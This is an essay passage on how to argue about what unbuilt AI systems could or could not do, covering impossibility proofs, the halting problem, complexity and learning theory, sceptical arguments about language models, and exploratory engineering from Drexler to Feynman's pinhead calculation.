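# Arguing about what unbuilt AI systems could or could not do: concrete designs and the limits set by computing theory

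## What can be claimed about a machine nobody has built

Much of the argument about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that do not exist yet. Engineers, critics and officials disagree over what such a system could do, what it could never do, and whether some method would keep it safe. They cannot test an unbuilt system, so they have to reason from designs, physical law or mathematics. For example, one person might claim that an AI system could run a hospital pharmacy without human help, and another that no AI system ever could.

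These claims need different support. "An AI system could run the pharmacy" is a possibility claim, a claim that some system could do a given task, and one example establishes it. The example may be a working system or a design on paper that other people can check and find sound. (Producing such designs for devices nobody can yet build is called exploratory engineering.) A thousand failed designs would not count against the claim. "No AI system could ever run the pharmacy" is an impossibility claim, and it has to hold for every system in a stated class, including designs nobody has thought of, so showing that ten proposed pharmacy systems would fail does not establish it.

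A claim that no machine will ever do something usually rests on the failure of the methods its author knows, which is evidence about those methods only. The physicist Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, recalls claims that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top-ranked professional at Go, both of which machines have since done. These examples are a little unfair, since Fox picked claims that had already failed, and many other "never" claims have not been refuted.

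Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, which gives a claim about all of them that many chances to be false and a claim about at least one that many chances to be true. This is a good reason to be suspicious of claims about all designs, but it treats each design as an independent case, and a single proof can cover infinitely many cases. The ancient Greeks proved that no fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly 2 by assuming that one did, writing it in lowest terms, as every fraction can be, and deriving a contradiction. An impossibility claim about machines likewise needs a feature that every machine in the class shares and an argument from that feature to the limit. The theory of computation starts from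 the fact that every computer, whatever its design, follows an algorithm.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions, such as the school method for long division, that a clerk could follow without using judgment. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made this idea exact by describing an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape marked into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table lists the symbol to write, the state to enter next, and whether the head moves left or right.

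A Turing machine that adds one to a number needs only two rules. If the head is on a stroke, the machine leaves it alone and moves right. If the head is on a blank square, the machine writes a stroke and halts. When the tape starts with three strokes, representing the number three, and the head is on the leftmost, the machine ends with four. Machines with more rules can do long division or play chess, and some, called universal, can imitate any other Turing machine given a description of it. As Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) point out in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, "algorithm" can also mean source code in any common programming language instead of a Turing machine, because the definitions are equivalent.

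The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, says that a Turing machine can compute everything that a clerk with paper and unlimited patience could work out. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "what a clerk could work out" is an informal idea. Turing placed it "between a theorem and a definition". The evidence for it is that every rival definition so far has picked out the same set of computable functions.

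The physical Church–Turing thesis is stronger, and it is the version that matters for unbuilt machines. According to this thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that any physical process can compute, whether in a box of gas, a brain or a black hole. Fox argues that quantum mechanics, as far as anyone knows, underlies everything in the universe, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. Exotic hardware can therefore change how fast a machine computes an answer, but not which questions have a computable answer. The first premise is the weak point, because physicists may yet revise their laws, and Fox concedes that nobody may ever know them fully.

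### A question no program can always answer

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. This can be hard even for a very short program. For example, a short program can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, such that a^n + b^n = c^n, and stop if it finds them. It never stops, because no such numbers exist. This is Fermat's Last Theorem, which went unproved for more than three centuries until Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994.

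Englert and colleagues show why running a program and watching it can't always settle whether it halts. If the program halts at step one million, the watcher can answer yes at that point, but if it never halts, the watcher waits forever without being able to answer no.

No cleverer approach works in every case either, and the proof is short. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of a program and an input, and always correctly reports "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H as part of a new program, D. D takes the text of a program, as compilers do, and uses H to determine what that program would do when given its own text as input. D then enters an endless loop if H reports "halts", and stops if H reports "runs forever".

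D can be given its own text as input. If D then halts, H must have reported "halts", which makes D loop forever. If D runs forever, H must have reported "runs forever", which makes D stop. Both cases are contradictory, so D cannot exist. Building D from H takes only routine programming, so H cannot exist either.

The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This result is a true impossibility claim and a good model for others. The proof relies only on the fact that a program can be put inside another program. It assumes nothing about the program's speed, its memory, when it was invented or how talented its author was, so it covers even programs that nobody has conceived.

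The theorem excludes only a single method that works for all cases. Many programs are easy to judge; one with no loops or jumps, for example, always halts. Englert and colleagues stress that an algorithm may answer correctly for many inputs, so long as it errs or gives no answer on others. Whether the theorem bears on predicting an AI system's behaviour depends on whether anyone needs a method for all cases.

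### What an answer costs

A problem can be solvable in principle but take too long to solve in practice. Suppose one algorithm takes n² steps on an input of size n and another takes 2^n. For n = 100, the first needs ten thousand steps and the second about 10^30, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Complexity theory, which Stephen Cook and Richard Karp founded in the early 1970s, studies this kind of difference. The rough dividing line is between running times that grow like a fixed power of n, called polynomial, and those that grow faster. A problem that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time is called intractable.

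P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short justification that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painful but checking a finished grid takes seconds. The theory applies to Sudoku on ever larger grids, because it concerns how running time grows with the size of the problem. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and it remained open at the end of November 2026.

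3-SAT is the standard example of an NP problem that looks hard. The input is a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. Checking one setting is quick, but n variables have 2^n possible settings, and the simplest method is to try them all.

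Theorists compare the difficulty of problems by reduction. Suppose a program can tell, from any list of who knows whom, whether the list contains five people who all know one another. A host who wants five guests who are all strangers to one another can use the same program by swapping "knows" and "does not know" throughout the list before running it. The host has reduced the strangers problem to the acquaintances problem, so the acquaintances problem is at least as hard. To show that a new problem is hard, one has to translate a known hard problem into it. People often do the reverse, which doesn't show that the new problem is hard, because easy problems can be translated into hard ones too.

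Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, whose usual form is 3-SAT. A problem that every NP problem reduces to is called NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as everything in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP.

That is one of the reasons Bill Gasarch gives for believing P ≠ NP in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Another, which he finds less compelling, is that a great many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. Neither reason is a proof. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97%, then 95%, then 96%, as news of other results came in during the autumn. Most claims that a practical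 problem is intractable are therefore conditional on P ≠ NP or on some stronger assumption.

The drop to 95% came from the failure of one such assumption. Since 1999 theorists had derived many other hardness results from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic proved it false by giving a faster algorithm, which is enough to refute a claim that none exists. Fortnow cautions in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but have not been refuted, so they may still be true. He adds that the new algorithm does not help with problems such as the travelling salesman's, the search for a shortest round trip, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many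 variables.

The algorithm does not help anyone solve 3-SAT in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Theorems about growth describe what happens as inputs get bigger without limit, and every input anyone will ever meet may be too small to show the growth they describe. A proof that P = NP might therefore yield no usable method, and a problem proved intractable might still be solvable at every practical size.

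An algorithm's running time on the hardest inputs of a given size (the worst case) can also be much longer than its running time on typical inputs (the average case). One common sorting method takes the first item in a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each part. It makes roughly 28 million comparisons on a well-shuffled list of a million items, but about 500 billion if the list is already in order, because each split then removes just one item. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an NP-hard problem may still have an algorithm that quickly handles nearly every input anyone cares about. Claims about the average case require knowing which inputs turn up and how often, and nobody knows that for most real-world tasks.

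### Learning from examples

A modern AI system acquires its behaviour from data rather than from rules written out by programmers, so a third body of theory applies, which Leslie Valiant began in 1984. In this theory, a task is learnable if a system can pick it up from a feasible number of examples with feasible computation.

Suppose the hospital's records describe each prescription by twenty yes-or-no facts, which vary independently like coin tosses, and a hidden rule determines which prescriptions need a second check. If the learner assumes that the rule depends on a single fact being true, there are twenty candidate rules. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones, so after ten examples usually only the right rule is left. If the learner assumes nothing, the rule could be any division of the 1,048,576 possible combinations into two groups, and even a million examples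 give no information about a combination that has not come up. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others, makes learning possible. Even when there are enough examples to single out one rule, there may be no fast method for finding it.

A task may be beyond a machine because it is uncomputable, because it is intractable, or because the machine cannot learn it. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses these differences to sort arguments against language models, and finds that a surprising number are about learnability, even when they seem intended as stronger claims. Guerzhoy also separates "cannot", which needs a proof, from "may be unable to", which is a conjecture. Offering a conjecture is reasonable as long as nobody later cites it as a result.

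### Two meanings of "lower bound"

The phrase "lower bound" has nearly opposite meanings on the two sides of these arguments. Someone who argues from designs uses it for the least that a system can do. If a checked design for a pharmacy robot fills 500 prescriptions an hour, then 500 an hour is a lower bound on what is achievable, and a better design may beat it. A complexity theorist uses it for the least time or memory needed to solve a problem. Proving that kind of lower bound takes a theorem about all algorithms, which rules out any future design that would beat it.

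Matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers and makes up much of the arithmetic inside AI systems, illustrates both designs and limits. For tables with n rows and n columns, the school method takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and in October 2026 OpenAI published one with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Each of these algorithms is a design that shows multiplication can be at least this fast. Complexity theorists call this an upper bound, because it caps the number of steps needed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that on 24 November OpenAI proved the matching lower bound: no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4.

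Before that proof, Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the true exponent was 2, which would require an algorithm that does not exist. Those who trusted the Exponential Time Hypothesis were also wrong, since the barrier it described does not exist. Both groups included people who knew the subject as well as anyone, but their confidence was no substitute for a design or a theorem.

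### Two limits that hold for every machine

Fox claims with high confidence that no machine, however intelligent, will transcend the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. The case for the first limit is that a machine is a physical object, so if one seemed to break a law, physicists would conclude that they had the law wrong. The case for the second is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which connects it to the first. A machine that computed an uncomputable function would have to do it by some physical process, and there is no such process in present physics.

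Neither limit rules out a machine that runs a pharmacy. Human pharmacists do the job, so it breaks no physical law. And if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, a Turing machine could compute whatever happens in a pharmacist's brain, given enough time. The same goes for any task that people already perform. A few people deny that the thesis covers brains; the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that human thought goes beyond what Turing machines can do. Anyone else who holds that machines will never match people at some task has to argue that it would take too much computation or be too hard to learn. The theorems about computation and learning mostly depend on unproved assumptions or concern the worst case, and they apply only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition, which "running a pharmacy well" does not have. Guerzhoy finds that even the sceptical arguments precise enough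 to state mathematically are far from provable.

The two limits give the optimist little support either. A task is computable if some program for it exists, and that is all the term means. A table listing the right response to every possible prescription of up to a thousand characters would count as such a program. With a hundred characters to choose from, the table would have more than 10^2000 entries, and nobody could write it down, let alone work out the right responses.

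## Stating the claim precisely and running two quick checks

A claim about what an AI system can do needs five parts before people can argue about it usefully: the task, the cases covered, what counts as success, the resources allowed (time, computing power, data and tools), and the class of systems. Without them, two people who agree may still argue about whether an AI system could run a hospital pharmacy, because one is picturing a machine that fills routine prescriptions while a pharmacist watches and the other is picturing one that handles every emergency alone.

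The claim "machines can translate" is true for many sentences and false for others. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects examples that strong translation models get wrong. One is a Latin prophecy that promises either a safe return or death in war, depending on where the reader pauses, and most models give only one of the meanings. Such failures matter to a diplomat working on a treaty, even if a tourist reading a menu can ignore them.

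The standard of success can matter even more. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proves that no computably enumerable set of models (one that a program could list) is free of hallucination "in all formal worlds". A formal world is a computable function that fixes the right answers, and the theorem covers every such function. Success means never making a mistake in any world, so a model that gets one answer in a billion wrong fails. The theorem therefore doesn't show that language models will always make things up at a troublesome rate, as the title alone might suggest.

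Whether a claim about an AI system is true can depend on the resources the system has. For example, a language model that is bad at long multiplication becomes good at it when it has a calculator.

People also extend claims about one kind of AI system to a wider class without noticing. PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head* reported that in May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that large language models "do not understand the physical world" and cannot plan hierarchically. LeCun was arguing against relying on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and was working on a different approach. Anyone who cites his remark to show that no AI system will reach human level is applying a claim about language models to all AI systems.

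### "AI will never do original science"

This sentence describes the task and the class of systems only vaguely, and it omits the other details a precise claim needs. It can be true, false, undecided or impossible to test, depending on how someone makes it precise.

| A precise version | What would refute it | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system will find a correct mathematical or scientific result that nobody knew before. | One such result | False: AI models found new algorithms in October 2026. |
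| Before 2035, no AI system will choose a question in biology, run the experiments and reach a new result without human help. | One such study before 2035 | Open, and the calendar will settle it. |
| No language model that has learned only from texts written before 1905 will arrive at the theory of relativity. | One such model | Open: a model that fails shows only that this model fails. |
| No AI system will correctly answer every precise mathematical question. | A method that always works | True: the halting problem rules out such a method. |
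| Nothing an AI system produces is original, because the originality belongs to the people who made it. | No output could | It depends on what "original" means. |

Only the version about every mathematical question has a proof. It has little to do with original science, since no scientist can answer every question either. The danger is that an audience may remember the proof as establishing the sweeping version.

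The version of the claim about who deserves the credit dates back at least to the 1840s. Ada Lovelace wrote then that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing (1950) asked in reply who could be certain that their own original work had not grown out of what a teacher taught them. He also observed that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that could originate things. Lovelace's evidence gave no reason to believe that the Engine could originate things, but it did not rule this out.

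### Five obstacles

Once a claim is precise, one can look for the obstacle its author has in mind. Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by obstacle. Human-level use of language may be uncomputable, intractable or unlearnable.

Guerzhoy adds two obstacles to these. The first is that a model may lack the capacity to represent the skill, so that no setting of its internal numbers would produce the right behaviour, however long it was trained. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert established such a limit in 1969 for the perceptron, an early neural network. A single-layer perceptron cannot represent even the rule "exactly one of these two inputs is on". The second obstacle is that using language is not a computational process at all, which would make it a category error to expect a computer to do it.

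Guerzhoy's distinction between "cannot" and "may be unable to" applies to both uncomputability and intractability. Someone who says only that human-level language may be intractable does not have to prove anything about every algorithm, but this weaker claim also supports much less. It is a reason not to rely entirely on a project's success, but it does not show that the project will fail. Guerzhoy places the philosopher Jerry Fodor's best-known argument among these weaker claims. Fodor held that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, which is the problem of working out what changes and what stays the same when something happens. The general problem is intractable, but Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so a machine might not have to either.

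"Stochastic parrots" is harder to classify. Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase in 2021 to describe language models as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Guerzhoy takes this as a comparison with n-gram models, older programs that choose the next word by counting which words have followed the last few. An n-gram model that uses only the last four words cannot add two long numbers, however much it is trained, because some of the digits it needs fall outside those four words. This argument is correct about what n-gram models can represent. Whether it applies to modern language models depends on how closely they resemble n-gram models, and Guerzhoy thinks the resemblance is arguably real early in training and fades as training continues.

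The same comparison suggests an argument about learning. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 sequences of five words, far more than anyone has written down. A program that had to see each sequence before using it would never have enough data. This is a good argument against a program that cannot generalise, but it doesn't show whether language models can generalise.

LeCun's earlier argument, from 2022, concerns world models, which are internal representations of how things are and how they behave. On Guerzhoy's reading, LeCun holds that human-level language requires a world model and that language models have none. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as anyone likes. Guerzhoy therefore takes the dispute to be whether a language model can learn a world model from text,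 rather than whether it can represent one. As Landgrebe and Smith point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the approximation theorems do not show that training will find the right settings.

*Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, reverses LeCun's argument. The argument is that coherent speech plausibly requires a model of much of the world, and Anthropic's language model Claude speaks coherently, so Claude probably has such a model. LeCun accepts the same premise about what speech requires, but he is surer that the world model is missing, while the blogger is surer that the speech is good.

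Guerzhoy's finding that so many sceptical arguments are about learnability comes partly from the sorting rule. When a critic says that language models do not encode some mechanism, Guerzhoy classifies the claim as one about learnability by default, because of the approximation theorems. Another reader could classify some of these arguments differently. The finding is still useful, because what a system can learn depends on its data and inductive bias, and engineers can change both. A sceptic who argues that something cannot be learned from text has not given a reason to doubt a system that learns from video or from a robot's movements.

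Guerzhoy admits that translating an argument into mathematics loses some of it. However, an argument with enough nuance can be consistent with any evidence. In 2023 Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the New York Times that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking and that ChatGPT cannot balance creativity with constraint. This could mean that no language model will produce text that reads like moral thought, which an example could refute, or that moral thought is not computation, which no text could refute. Guerzhoy chooses the second reading as the more charitable, but the original does not settle which was meant. "Human-level language" is also hard to define. Guerzhoy suggests passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and concedes that not every sceptic would accept it. Bender and Alexander Koller, for example, argued in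 2020 that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", and a test of outputs does not show whether a system has learned meaning in their sense.

### Would the argument also rule out people?

People are physical systems that learn from limited experience. If an argument that no machine could do a task applies equally well to people, and people do the task, the argument must contain a mistake, even if we haven't found it yet.

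A machine's behavior can be governed by laws of nature even in a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. This is a reply to the argument that machines cannot cope with the unexpected because they only follow rules and no list of rules covers every situation. Turing considered a similar argument and agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", for every situation. But people's bodies always obey laws of nature, and people still cope with the unexpected.

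Guerzhoy applies the check to intractability. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP. But these are not the only choices, because intractability concerns how the computation needed grows as problems get bigger. Evolution had to solve a problem of one particular size, and it had billions of years and a whole planet in which to do so.

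The check is limited because the existence of people shows only that some physical system can do what people do, with the resources that people and their evolution had. It does not show that a language model can do it from text. Chomsky and colleagues contrast ChatGPT with a child, who picks up a language quickly "from minuscule data". Their argument passes the check because it rests on a difference between children and language models. That difference may not matter, though, since a company can supply far more data than a child hears.

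The check also doesn't work against someone who denies that minds compute. Roger Penrose, whose case starts from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof, accepts that brains are physical. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes Penrose's proposal that tiny structures in brain cells, called microtubules, act as antennae for undiscovered effects of quantum gravity. Penrose also conjectures that these effects include processes no Turing machine could compute. People could then do things that digital computers cannot, but the argument would depend on physical effects for which there is no evidence yet. Even if Penrose is right, an engineer might one day build a machine that uses these effects.

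Landgrebe and Smith avoid the check in another way. They claim that nobody can get the equations and starting conditions needed to compute a brain's behaviour, not that the behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had them. A full physical simulation would need the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with everything in the surroundings that affects them. Replying that the brain is a physical system does not answer this argument, because Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists and already agree that it is.

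Landgrebe and Smith also make an argument about learning, which they illustrate with a gamble. In each round a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds the average is more than 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of it left. Processes like this, where the average over many cases does not describe what happens to one case over time, are called non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is non-ergodic in a much more complicated way, so past data never properly represent the future, and a model that did well in training is not guaranteed to do well afterwards.

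The check does apply here, because a pharmacist also learned from past cases, works in a changing world and has no guarantee, and yet pharmacists manage. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answered an earlier version of the argument similarly. Landgrebe and Smith had asked for self-driving cars as reliable as a mathematical proof, and Rapaport replied that the important question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Rapaport also noted that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only that no *known* type of mathematical model fits a complex system, which doesn't rule out types nobody has invented yet. Their argument also assumes that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and mind in software. That premise needs more support than they give it, because evolution made brains without a model of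 anything.

### Would it also rule out something machines already do?

The other check is whether the argument would also rule out machines that already exist. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, applied this check to a claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. The proof would equally have ruled out the image classifiers that engineers had built by 2012.

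Someone whose argument rules out something machines already appear to do can deny that machines really do it. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about data seems to rule out much of what language models do, such as fixing faults in unfamiliar software. They reply that a partial model of a complex system can still be useful, and that test scores exaggerate what language models can do. Their best evidence about test scores comes from OpenAI, which in February 2026 stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

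The memorised solutions support Landgrebe and Smith, because a model that has seen the answer gets credit for a skill it may lack. The flawed problems partly support the other side, because some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which made the models look worse than they were. The algorithms of October 2026 are better evidence than any test score, because an AI model cannot have memorised an algorithm that did not yet exist.

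The existing achievement also has to fall within the argument's scope. A chess program doesn't refute an argument about conversation. Similarly, if someone argues that a task needs more examples than the world contains, a machine that learned an easier task from a million examples doesn't refute that argument.

This check does not work on category-error arguments. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and "know that it had written it". No sonnet, however good, could show that a machine had met that standard. Turing replied that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so by the same reasoning nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks.

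### The record of "never"

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the philosopher and translation researcher Bar-Hillel (1960) made an unusually precise claim about what computers could never do. In his example, Little John finds his toy box, and "the box was in the pen". Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out that "pen" here means a playpen. A reader knows that toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought that giving a machine such knowledge would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical".

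Farrell (2024), in *You, human*, reported that GPT-4 translated "pen" into Italian as the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL chose a word for an enclosure. Farrell maintains that Bar-Hillel is still right because machines lack the knowledge of the world that people bring to a text. Farrell also offers a new example, the Italian title of a Monty Python film, which GPT-4 kept getting wrong. But Bar-Hillel's claim was about every imaginable program, so one program's success refutes it even if GPT-4 fails.

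Bar-Hillel had ruled out in advance any success that relied on an ad hoc trick that would fail on the next example. A memorised answer could be such a trick, and the toy-box sentence is famous enough that it has probably been in the training data of many models. When the writer of The Universe of Discourse asked Claude about it in February 2026, Claude took "pen" to mean an enclosure and explained that a box would not fit in a writing pen. The writer, worried about memorisation, then asked about "what suit was the king", and Claude correctly chose the playing-card meaning. So the claim about every imaginable program looks false, although *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) cites several studies in which language models struggled with words in their rarer senses.

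Bar-Hillel was right that understanding the sentence takes knowledge of the world, and may have been right that nobody could write all of that knowledge down. Doug Lenat spent forty years trying to do so in a project called Cyc. But Bar-Hillel was wrong to treat writing it down as the only way to get it into a machine, because language models learned a good deal of it from text.

Bender and Koller's case took much less time. They noticed that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, gave wrong answers when asked to complete "Three plus five equals". In 2020 they argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system that had learned from text alone. GPT-3 came out the same year and could do such sums. Guerzhoy, who recounts the case, leaves open whether GPT-3 had learned something like a world model or had just had more training.

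Some entries in the record are not really "never" claims. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told the journalist George Johnson that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game, "maybe even longer". Johnson's 1997 article is Fox's source for the failed claim about Go. Johnson recalled the prediction in a 2016 New York Times article, reprinted in Deccan Herald, after the program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hut was badly wrong about the date, but he allowed that a machine would win eventually.

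These failures are a poor argument against the next "never" claim, partly because a machine that does the task can refute such a claim, but no event can confirm it. A correct claim stays open unless someone proves it. A list of the "never" claims that events have settled will therefore contain only failures, however many of the others are correct.

Turing thought that people usually based such claims on the machines they had seen, and assumed that all machines must be ugly, specialised and limited because those were. Someone who dismisses a new claim because earlier sceptics were wrong makes the same kind of generalisation, from past sceptics to all sceptics. The record is a reason to distrust claims that rest on nobody having thought of a method, which was Bar-Hillel's mistake, but not to distrust proofs. AlphaGo's victory, for example, does not weaken the proof that no program can solve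 the halting problem.

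## Showing that something can be done by giving a design

In 1960, either a working program that understood the sentence about the toy box or a sound design for one would have refuted Bar-Hillel, but nobody had either. For some other machines, people had a convincing design long before they could build them.

Rockets are the standard example. In the early twentieth century, no factory could make a vehicle large and light enough to reach orbit. But physicists understood how rockets work, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes an essay in which Drexler, an engineer, recalls that this made engineers who had studied the matter confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. Drexler calls such work exploratory engineering. Its output is knowledge about what a future engineer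 could make, rather than a product as in ordinary engineering.

### Drexler's method

Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* (quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*) gives three rules: explore kinds of systems that current tools can't build, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer.

The rule about current science excludes a lot. Szabo (1994) writes in *Theoretical Applied Science* that it excludes wormholes, because the physics behind them is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts, because they would need a theory nobody has. In *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, Phoenix quotes a stricter rule from Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which rejects any device that would need materials stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models.

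Drexler's *Nanosystems* is about atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by guiding reactive molecules into place. According to the contents list, Drexler first works out how far heat shakes small parts, how often they break and how much energy they waste. He then designs bearings, gears and motors, and finally combines these into a factory. He told Open Philanthropy (2015) that he had aimed for a more conservative standard of proof in the book than in his earlier popular writing.

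Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, explains why he uses stiff, diamond-like parts. A chemist's formulas for the forces between atoms always contain small errors. These errors barely affect the predicted behaviour of a stiff part, but they can spoil a prediction of how a protein folds, which depends on a delicate balance of energies. Stiff parts are therefore easy to model, but they are also among the hardest things to synthesise. Drexler accepts this because, with present tools, an engineer has to choose between a design that a laboratory might soon make and one that a computer can reliably analyse.

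Drexler also leaves wide safety margins. If a model may be wrong by 10% for reasons nobody understands, a scientist would try to find out why, but Drexler's engineer adds a 50% margin and continues with the design. Heat, for example, can knock a molecular part out of position if the energy barrier holding it there is too low, so Drexler typically asks for a barrier more than 50 times the thermal energy. The chance that a given jolt gets the part over such a barrier is roughly e^-50, or 2 in 10^22. At a trillion jolts a second, the part would slip about once in 160 years. With a barrier of 30 times the thermal energy, it would slip about every ten seconds.

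Margins like these make a machine bulkier or slower than necessary, but that doesn't weaken Drexler's argument, because he claims only that a machine can do at least this much.

A long design can go wrong in many places. In the foreword to Drexler's *Engines Of Creation*, Marvin Minsky held that each step in a long chain of reasoning needs several supports. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives Drexler's calculation of how much it helps to have several versions of each part. Suppose a system needs a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall, and each proposed version of these parts has a 50% chance of working. With one version of each, the chance that all five work is 0.5^5, about 3%. With ten versions of each, the chance that all ten pumps fail is 0.5^10, about 0.1%, and the chance that every part has at least one working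 version is (1 − 0.5^10)^5, or 99.5%.

That figure depends on the failures being independent. If all ten pumps rely on the same idea about friction, they will fail together if it is wrong. If there is a 20% chance that it is wrong, adding more pumps that rely on it cannot raise the overall chance of success above 80%. The figure also depends on any working pump fitting any working motor.

Even a flawless design doesn't show when a system will be built. Szabo stresses that the method shows what can happen, not what will. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* objects that it therefore tells us little about how soon a capability will arrive. Drexler would probably agree, since he describes his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law".

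### An encyclopaedia on a pinhead

The physicist Richard Feynman gave a short example of this kind of reasoning in a December 1959 lecture. He asked whether anyone could write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin.

A pinhead is about 1/16 of an inch across. Magnified 25,000 times, it would be about 130 feet across, with an area of about 13,300 square feet. If the encyclopaedia has 24,000 pages, that leaves about 80 square inches for each, the area of an eight-by-ten-inch page. So the text fits on the pinhead if it is shrunk by a factor of 25,000.

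Feynman then checked that matter is fine-grained enough to hold writing that small. The smallest dot that matters in a printed picture is about 1/120 of an inch wide, about the smallest the eye can make out. Shrunk 25,000 times, it is about 80 angstroms wide (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre), or 32 atoms of an ordinary metal. The dot covers about 1,000 atoms, which is plenty. If Feynman had overestimated the width of a pinhead by a factor of two, each dot would still cover about 250 atoms.

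This calculation shows that there is room on the pin, but not how to write on it. According to the American Physical Society (APS), Feynman acknowledged that the writing would take better manufacturing techniques and instruments, particularly a hundredfold improvement in electron microscopes. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible, a much shorter text, on an area smaller than a pinhead.

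### Bickerton's proof that rockets cannot reach the Moon

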